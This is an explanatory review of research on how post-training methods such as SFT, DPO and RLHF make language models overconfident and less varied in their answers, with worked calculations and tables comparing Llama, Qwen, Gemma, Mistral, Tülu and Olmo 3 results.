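The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

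| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 14 points. Over all 100 answers, the model is 81% confident and 71% accurate, a difference of 10 points. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the first group does not cancel overconfidence in the other two.

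*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE depends on how researchers choose the groups, and that a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model in the table could do this by claiming 71% confidence each time, but that wouldn't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

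Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC. It is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A model that is 99% confident in every correct answer and 98% confident in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its ECE is poor unless nearly all its answers are correct.

Researchers also have several ways to measure a model's confidence. They can take the probability it assigns to an answer, count how often it repeats the answer when asked again, or ask it how sure it is. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

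### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence is two graphs in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. They plot the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer against how often such answers were correct, for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The post-trained model's points lie well away from it, especially for answers given probabilities between about 60% and 90%.

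Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their RLHF model was poorly calibrated, but that a simple adjustment to its *temperature* largely fixed the problem. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 3, a split of 99% to 1% becomes 82% to 18%. Because this never changes the order of the answers, it can restore calibration only if the model was still more confident in the answers that were more likely to be right.

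Later evidence comes mainly from open models, because companies have stopped publishing calibration graphs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why prediction leads to calibration

Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, and that answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss in prediction training is

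−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The loss is 1.39 when q is 99%, 0.76 when q is 90%, and reaches its minimum of 0.61 when q is 70%. Training on prediction therefore penalises overconfidence.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no such effect. The average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which keeps rising until q reaches 100%, so only the KL penalty keeps q below that. If the starting model is calibrated, it gives A a probability of 70%. By the exact solution for RLHF given earlier, training raises this to 78% at λ = 1 and 99.2% at λ = 0.1. A is still right only 70% of the time, so at λ = 0.1 the model is about 29 points overconfident, even though it has lost no information.

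This covers answers that are a single token, such as the letter of an option. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore define *semantic calibration*. They put each question to a model 50 times and group the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris. In a calibrated model, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where the model is 70% confident.

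Nobody trains base models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that they become calibrated because a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Say a model is 70% confident on a set of questions with two possible answers, but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% whenever it is 70% would reduce its loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

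The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that long training finds all the improvements that are easy to learn, and that the model can anticipate, before it writes the first word, how its answers would be spread over the possible meanings. The second assumption is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation, so the theory predicts that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step.

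Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were calibrated about as well as the large ones. When base models reasoned through school mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next one. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

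They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT model were both better calibrated than the version trained with SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is consistent with the theory, since SFT uses the same loss as text prediction and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one family of models. And while the theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive preference tuning, it does not imply that calibration must be lost.

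The theory also does not imply that base models are a reliable guide to the truth in general. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, because such questions are not typical of the training text.

### Twelve models, six pairs

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. It tests each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's bare prompt and once in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

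| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with bare prompt | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
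| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 15.8. The chat format accounted for only 2.7 points of the increase in ECE, so most of it must come from the training. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model. These ECE figures cover all four options for each question, while many other studies count only the option the model rates most likely, so they are best compared with each other and not with figures from those studies.

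The team also found that the models were more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own. They showed each model a question with a possible answer, placed in either the user's message or the assistant's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The difference averaged 16 points when the researchers measured the probability that the model would call the answer true, and 27 points when the model had to choose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A tendency to agree with the user would presumably, on its own, have the opposite effect.

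Each pair consists of a base model and a finished chat model. The table is therefore strong evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, but it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Which stage is responsible?

Huang, Li and colleagues tested the intermediate versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) to separate the training stages. They used 22,267 questions about trivia and obscure facts, and called an answer confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

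| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

In the study by Huang, Li and colleagues, the error rate among the model's confident answers roughly tripled. SFT and DPO contributed similar amounts to this increase, and RLVR less. They emphasise that the number of confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, from 63 to 852, but this overstates the problem because the model also gave far more confident answers, most of them correct.

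In a second family, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The team attributes the fall to the SFT model answering in full sentences. Many words in a sentence have good alternatives, which lowers the average probability even if the model gives the fact itself a high probability. This shows how much the measure depends on the form of an answer. The paper's figures also need some caution because one table shows post-training lowering accuracy on these questions and another shows it raising accuracy.

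In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can make calibration much worse. They fine-tuned three base models on two collections of example answers, then tested them on two exams translated into dozens of languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 5 points to 32 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 2 to 7 on the same exam. In Yoruba, a language missing from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

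Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) at Amazon came to the opposite view of SFT in *Know When You're Wrong*. They took the chat version of Qwen3 4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 80.6% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5 | 80.9% |
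| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 78.5% |

SFT removed most of the overconfidence that the model already had. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its figures offer little support for this. ECE fell after both, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Since the starting model was already overconfident, the experiment could not show what either method would do to a well-calibrated one.

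The results on SFT probably conflict because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained their model on the same seven tasks they tested it on, and included examples in which it had to say whether an answer was correct. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained on general requests and tested on exams. Training a model to predict one kind of data should make it calibrated on that kind, but not necessarily on others. Ordinary SFT data may even teach overconfidence, if John Schulman is right that copying good answers can teach a model to make things up.

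DPO made overconfidence worse in the Mistral and Tülu 3 families, where it came straight after SFT, but not in Xie and colleagues' experiment, where the model was already overconfident. None of these stage-by-stage experiments includes RLHF in its original form, with human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. The evidence on that form still comes largely from older results by OpenAI and by Kadavath and colleagues.

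### How preference tuning could cause it

The reward model may be one cause of overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models used with PPO. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it found that these models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not the responses are correct.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra", and the reward model scores the confident version 0.2 higher. At λ = 0.1, RLHF would make the model choose the confident version 88% of the time. The result would be the same if both versions gave the wrong answer, Sydney.

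Developers have some control over the bias towards confident wording through their instructions to labellers, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests. The bias also can't easily explain GPT-4's graph, because each answer was a single letter.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that does apply to single letters. They blame *preference collapse*, in which a model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do. In the moon-landing example, this happened at λ = 0.1, where a slight preference for answer B made B dominate the output. Xiao and colleagues think the effect extends to choices not covered in training, including the choice between A, B, C and D in an exam, so that the model puts most of its probability on one letter, right or wrong. Their preference-tuned models show this pattern,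 though that alone doesn't prove that preference collapse is the cause.

DPO's loss could make the collapse worse. For one labelled pair, the loss is −log σ(λΔ), where Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Its slope, −λσ(−λΔ), is negative for every finite Δ. Each further step of training therefore increases Δ, as Huang, Li and colleagues stress.

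If a hundred people had judged the pair and 45 had chosen the other answer, their votes would limit the gap, which would settle at Δ = 2 for λ = 0.1. A single label per pair doesn't record this disagreement, and nothing in that pair's loss stops the gap from growing.

Huang, Li and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes through the data as a stress test. The model made 1,630 confident errors after the first pass and 2,409 after the eighth, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Stopping early would avoid much of this decline, but the model's expected calibration error was already 28 points after one pass.

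### Answering and believing

Some researchers think that graphs like GPT-4's are weaker evidence than they look. If a model's information favours A over B by 80% to 20%, an assistant should tell every user A, or better still "probably A", rather than tell one user in five B. A base model is trained to predict what comes next, so its probability of writing A can also serve as an estimate of the probability that A is right. Once a model has learned to give the best answer it can, these two probabilities need not match. It may write A almost every time, and so look badly overconfident on the graph, without having lost any of its information about how doubtful A is.

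A simple calculation shows how the information could survive RLHF. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, that each earns an average reward equal to its chance of being right, and that λ = 0.1. The table shows how RLHF changes the probability of the more likely answer.

| Chance of being right | Probability after RLHF | Probability after a temperature of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 61% |
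| 70% | 99.2% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |

RLHF pushes all three probabilities towards 100% but keeps them in order, and a single temperature adjustment brings them close to their original values. This may be why the repair by Kadavath and colleagues worked so well. The repair relies on rewards that track the truth. If the reward model scores a popular error above the correct answer, RLHF can change the order of the answers, and adjusting the temperature can't restore it.

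Tests on real models give the reply some support. Xie and colleagues measured the confidence of five post-trained models on seven tasks. For four tasks they used the probability of the label the model chose, and for the other three they used the probability that the model would call its own answer correct. The models' average AUROC over all seven tasks was between 75% and 81%, so their confidence still usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their ECE was between 11 and 26 points, which means that their confidence levels were a poor match for their actual accuracy.

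Huang, Li and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result. They sampled answers repeatedly and treated disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. The AUROC of this method was 78% for base models but only 51% for post-trained ones, which is close to guessing. Yet a model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat it whether it is sure or not. The test therefore shows that repetition is no longer a useful sign of confidence after post-training, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost information about how sure it is.

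A distorted confidence scale still causes practical problems. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever a model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the Qwen3 chat model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most of the model's confidence scores were close to 0% or 100%. After their SFT repair, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. The system could then get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

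### Can a model say how sure it is?

The reply also depends on the answer including a word like "probably". Always giving the likeliest answer does users no harm if the answer also indicates how doubtful it is. Most people who use a chatbot never see its probabilities, so the confidence expressed in its wording may matter more to them than anything on GPT-4's graph.

Earlier studies disagree about how well models state their confidence. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise them, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people talk. Both could be right, since stated confidence can be too high and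 still be better calibrated than the probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own results are much less encouraging. When they asked the models for a percentage, the ECE averaged 61 points for the six post-trained models and 39 for the base models. The post-trained models had averaged only 22 when the researchers read their probabilities directly.

However, their test was unusually hard. They asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers the model judged were wrong. A model that was 90% confident in every option would be 65 points too confident. This is a good test of whether a model can reject a bad answer, but a poorer guide to how overconfident it is about its own answers, because it would seldom have chosen most of those options.

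Telling a model to express uncertainty does not solve the problem either. When Huang, Li and colleagues gave a Llama 3 chat model this instruction, fewer than 6% of its confident errors went away, and it kept only 65% of its correct answers. The model became more hesitant in general but not much better at hesitating on the right questions.

### Repairs

Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the calibration of four open models, three of which had been through DPO. They gave each model a short round of SFT on 3,000 questions from three exams, with the correct answers, then tested it on other questions from those exams and on a fourth exam that the training had not covered. For comparison, they tried adjusting the temperature. The table gives the ECE in points.

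| Model | Same exams: before | Temperature | SFT | New exam: before | Temperature | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On the familiar exams, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20 points to 2–7. Accuracy rose slightly, and GPT-4 rated the models' chat answers about as good as before. The models could therefore be good assistants without being so poorly calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

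Adjusting the temperature takes far less compute than SFT and did about as well on the new exam for two of the models. It barely helped Olmo 2 on that exam, though it had worked well on the familiar ones. A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another, which is a problem for a chatbot that has to answer all kinds of questions.

When Xiao and colleagues trained the models more heavily with SFT, the Tülu model's accuracy on the familiar exams rose from 62% to 83%. But its ECE was 9 points instead of 2.4, even with an extra term in the objective to keep calibration error down.

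Other repairs change the original training. Huang, Lu and colleagues used *label smoothing*, which trains a model to give most of the probability to the example answer's next token and spread a little over all the others. This lowered ECE in every comparison. The Gemma model whose ECE was 32 points after ordinary SFT had an ECE of only 4 with smoothing, and its accuracy barely changed. For Llama 3.1 on the harder of the two exams, ECE fell by less than 2 points.

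For DPO, Huang, Li and colleagues capped the gap between preferred and rejected answers, using a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. In their stress test, this cut confident errors after eight training passes by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559, and kept accuracy at 47.6%. After one pass it cut them by just 2%, because few gaps had grown large enough to reach the cap. The cap prevents further harm from long training but does little about overconfidence the model has already acquired.

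Because models are biased towards their own answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as though the user had proposed it, then asking the model how likely the answer is to be right. This requires no retraining. Across their six models, it lowered ECE by an average of 10 points when they measured the probability of "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 26 when they asked for a verbal rating.

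## Does RLHF narrow what models say?

As *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* notes, people often complain that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes. Researchers use the terms *diversity collapse* and *mode collapse* when a model's answers to the same prompt become much more alike after post-training. Some narrowing is good, since a question like 7 × 8 has only one correct answer. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing goes beyond such cases and whether RLHF causes it.

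### The 2022 claim and its correction

In November 2022, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong, under a title that originally ended with "due to RLHF". The post compared davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly favored. text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

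Janus also asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real. The model replied almost every time that there was no single answer. When Janus rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves. Raising the temperature, an adjustment that corrects some overconfident models, did not restore the lost variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

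Eleven days later, Janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters pointed to newly released OpenAI documentation, which showed that the company had used SFT on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have influenced the model indirectly. Jan Leike told one commenter that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and if some of those had been trained with RLHF, SFT could have passed on their tendencies.

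Others on the forum argued that almost all the differences Janus had described came from SFT. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture tested this on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the preference for 97 was gone, and that the base model was not consistently more varied than the two fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty kept the RLHF model close to its starting point, while SFT usually has no such penalty.

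The test used only a few prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which came out after they had written the post, did show RLHF making a model's probabilities more concentrated. A commenter also objected to measuring how evenly each model spread its probability over the next token, because a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story every time. Janus's post gives an example from Paul Christiano, in which OpenAI accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive text and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. Each word in those stories could still have been quite unpredictable.

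### Controlled comparisons

The study by Kirk and colleagues described above was also an early controlled test of variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did, by several measures of both wording and meaning. Different summaries of one post were more alike, and so were summaries of different posts. In instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between RLHF and SFT.

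Some later studies attributed the narrowing to SFT, some to DPO and some to the reward-based stage. They used different models, tasks and training data, so it was hard to tell whether they found differences between methods or between data sets.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a better comparison by using Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at each stage of its training. They studied three lines of models that start from the same base model, with 7 billion parameters:

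- **Think** models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
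- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

For each prompt in 15 tasks, the team collected 16 answers from every model. A separate language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. The team's main measure was the average distance between pairs of answers. The table shows how each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

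| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT appears to account for nearly all the loss of variety, but DPO played a much larger part in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because SFT had already removed most of Think's variety, while the Instruct model still had variety to lose when DPO began.

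The −38 for Instruct is also a net figure. Instruct began its SFT, a second round of imitation, from a model with only 38% of the base model's variety and finished with 62%, so this round added variety. The broader range of sources is the likely reason, though the team notes that retraining any collapsed model might have a similar effect.

These results suggest that much of the loss of variety, though not all, is due to the training data rather than the choice of method. The two lines finished at almost the same level, so the data seem to affect when and how suddenly variety disappears more than how much remains. Karouzos and colleagues expect that broader data would slow the decline but might not raise the final level. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct and Think started SFT from different models. In addition, no person judged Olmo 3's preference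 pairs.

Reinforcement learning can leave variety almost intact, as it did in the RL-Zero models, but the quality of their answers was lower. They got between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%.

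The study also supports the commenter who objected to measuring variety token by token. The final version of Think wrote stories that differed more in wording (a score of 0.80, up from 0.23) but less in meaning (a distance of 0.20, down from 0.54).

To test whether long reasoning pushes the Think models towards a single answer, the researchers made them skip it. The variety of their answers did not recover, and accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers.

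### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones?

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers can be checked, and measured variety first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training cuts the average distance between all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and between correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08. The drops are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the lost diversity comes from narrowing among correct answers and the other 40% from removing varied errors.

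Narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss of diversity on a test of precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The low programming figures may understate how much post-training narrows correct answers, since Think's correct solutions were rather similar on a separate measure of program structure.

This loss matters in practice because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, which helps if the attempts differ enough for their errors to cancel out. On school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. But on an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% without voting.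 The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Voting among 16 sampled answers made every model worse on questions that invite common misconceptions. If most of a model's answers repeat the misconception, the vote selects it.

### What the examples contain

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also found that SFT can cause much of the narrowing. They asked models to write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label features of each story, such as its setting, genre and main character's name. Larger Qwen and Llama base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the companies' post-trained versions, the larger models wrote less varied stories.

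In their own SFT runs, the models that fitted the training data best produced the least varied output, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. They propose that SFT data cover a narrow range of content, and that larger models are better at copying the data, including its narrow range.

Skobelev and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result, that more SFT data makes the variety of a model's answers more realistic. They measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three survey answers, the chance that two random people agree is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. The model's figure divided by the human one is above 1 if the model is too repetitive and below 1 if it is too varied.

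They tested four small chat models on three large social surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on real people's answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where the team measured how similar two programs were, the models started on both sides of the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved them closer to it. So some post-trained models are too varied, at least on some tasks.

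SFT should have this effect because it reduces KL(people ‖ model). A theorem shows that the gap between the model's chance of a match and the human chance is at most the square root of that divergence. If a model learned the human distribution perfectly, its answers would be exactly as varied as people's.

The two studies are compatible because SFT moves a model towards the variety in its training examples, which is small in typical chat data and large in a survey of thousands of people. Narrowing from preference tuning can't be explained the same way, because preference tuning does not aim to reproduce a distribution of answers.

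### Why preference tuning favours the obvious answer

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the narrowing to raters. People tend to like familiar text, and the team found signs of this *typicality bias* in human preference data. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the result, raters favoured responses to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the responses were equally correct. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

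As with the bias towards confident wording, RLHF can greatly amplify it. Suppose that three jokes are equally funny, and that the base model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Suppose also that the raters' only preference is for the familiar, so that each joke's reward is r(y) = 0.5 log p₀(y). They would then pick the most common joke over the second most common only 56% of the time. Putting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF gives

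q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(0.5 log p₀(y) / λ) = p₀(y)^(1 + 0.5/λ).

At λ = 1 the power is 1.5, and the model produces the three jokes 58%, 27% and 15% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the power is 6, and it produces the first joke 95% of the time. That makes it about 2.4 times as repetitive as the base model by Skobelev and colleagues' measure, even though the three jokes are equally funny.

Better raters would not solve the whole problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make this case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. According to Skobelev and colleagues, they show that common choices of reward and penalty produce an optimum concentrated on a single peak. The exact solution shows how this can happen. For any two answers A and B,

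log(q(A) / q(B)) = log(p₀(A) / p₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / λ.

The second term explains the moon-landing example, where a slight lead in reward became a large lead in frequency at λ = 0.1. If the two rewards are equal, this term is zero and the original imbalance stays. A joke that the base model tells 50 times as often as another will still be 50 times as common if raters like both equally. For the rarer joke to become equally common, its reward would have to be higher by λ log 50, which is 0.39 at λ = 0.1. If its reward were higher by another 0.3, it would be 20 times as common as the other joke.

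When λ is small, two good answers thus remain about equally likely only by near coincidence. Perfect optimisation does not help, because the narrow distribution is the optimum of the objective. A larger λ protects variety but also weakens the other effects the reward was meant to have.

Many researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction in which RLHF measures KL divergence, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest reversing it as one way to end up with more variety. That may not be enough, since GX-Chen and colleagues found concentrated optima in both directions. Karouzos and colleagues also mention dropping the KL penalty, as Olmo 3's developers did in the last stage of Think, where a little variety came back. When a program gives every correct answer the same reward and there is no penalty, the objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another, so it doesn't pull the model back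 to the most common one. But removing the penalty would be much riskier with a learned reward, as the wedding parties suggest.

### Is less variety worse?

Critics who care about creative writing argue strongly that RLHF narrows what models say. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, calls the loss of variety severe and blames it for the sameness of AI prose and for models' difficulty writing poems that don't rhyme. West and Potts (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*.

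The Olmo 3 results on stories complicate this. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, while sixteen from Think or Instruct contained only about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred stories by Think or Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Win rates from a machine judge have the usual weaknesses, but the margin for Think and Instruct is very large. The post-trained model is probably better for a parent who wants one bedtime story, but not for a magazine editor who receives hundreds of AI-written stories.

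The same tension appears when people write with a model's help. Skobelev and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI assistance could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. They also cite Anderson and colleagues (2024), who found that ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, than users of another creativity tool, but that different users' ideas were less distinct. AI assistance can therefore help individual writers while leaving readers with less variety, and a rater who compares two answers at a time can't detect that loss.

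Switching to another company's model may not make the output much more varied. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar output across many model families and sizes. Jiang and colleagues worry that long exposure to such text could make human thought more uniform. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Developers often train models on other companies' output, as Olmo 3's developers did with answers from GPT, and base models may have been trained on much of the same web text.

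Defenders of RLHF argue that narrowing is partly the purpose. Post-training is supposed to make bad answers rare, and a base model's variety includes rambling, irrelevant and wrong answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) are associated with the view that most of the lost variety is of this kind. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their test of correct answers that each side is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

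According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models have *more* variety when only high-quality output is counted. This can happen even if total variety falls. Suppose a base model writes sixteen different stories, of which three are readable, and a tuned model writes sixteen readable stories of five kinds. Total variety has dropped from sixteen to five, but the number of different stories worth reading has risen from three to five.

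This is a good reply for someone who will pick the best of several answers, but it is weaker where the base model was already fairly good. On school mathematics, about half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these contained the equivalent of 1.7 distinct solutions. The post-trained models gave nearly twice as many correct answers, about 15, but these contained the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.6 distinct solutions.

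### Getting variety back

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the prompt, which requires no training. Zhang and colleagues' method, *verbalized sampling*, asks a model for several possible answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%. With a small Llama model, the gap was only 3 points.

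Springer and colleagues likewise found that asking for several stories together made them more varied. Post-trained models' stories were still much less varied than base models', and in the Qwen family, larger models' stories were still less varied than smaller models'.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several other methods that change the training, including DivPO, which selects training pairs to preserve good but rare answers, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. These methods address the typicality bias fairly directly, since they give unusual answers some of the credit that raters withhold. They also require the developer to decide how much quality to give up for unusual answers.

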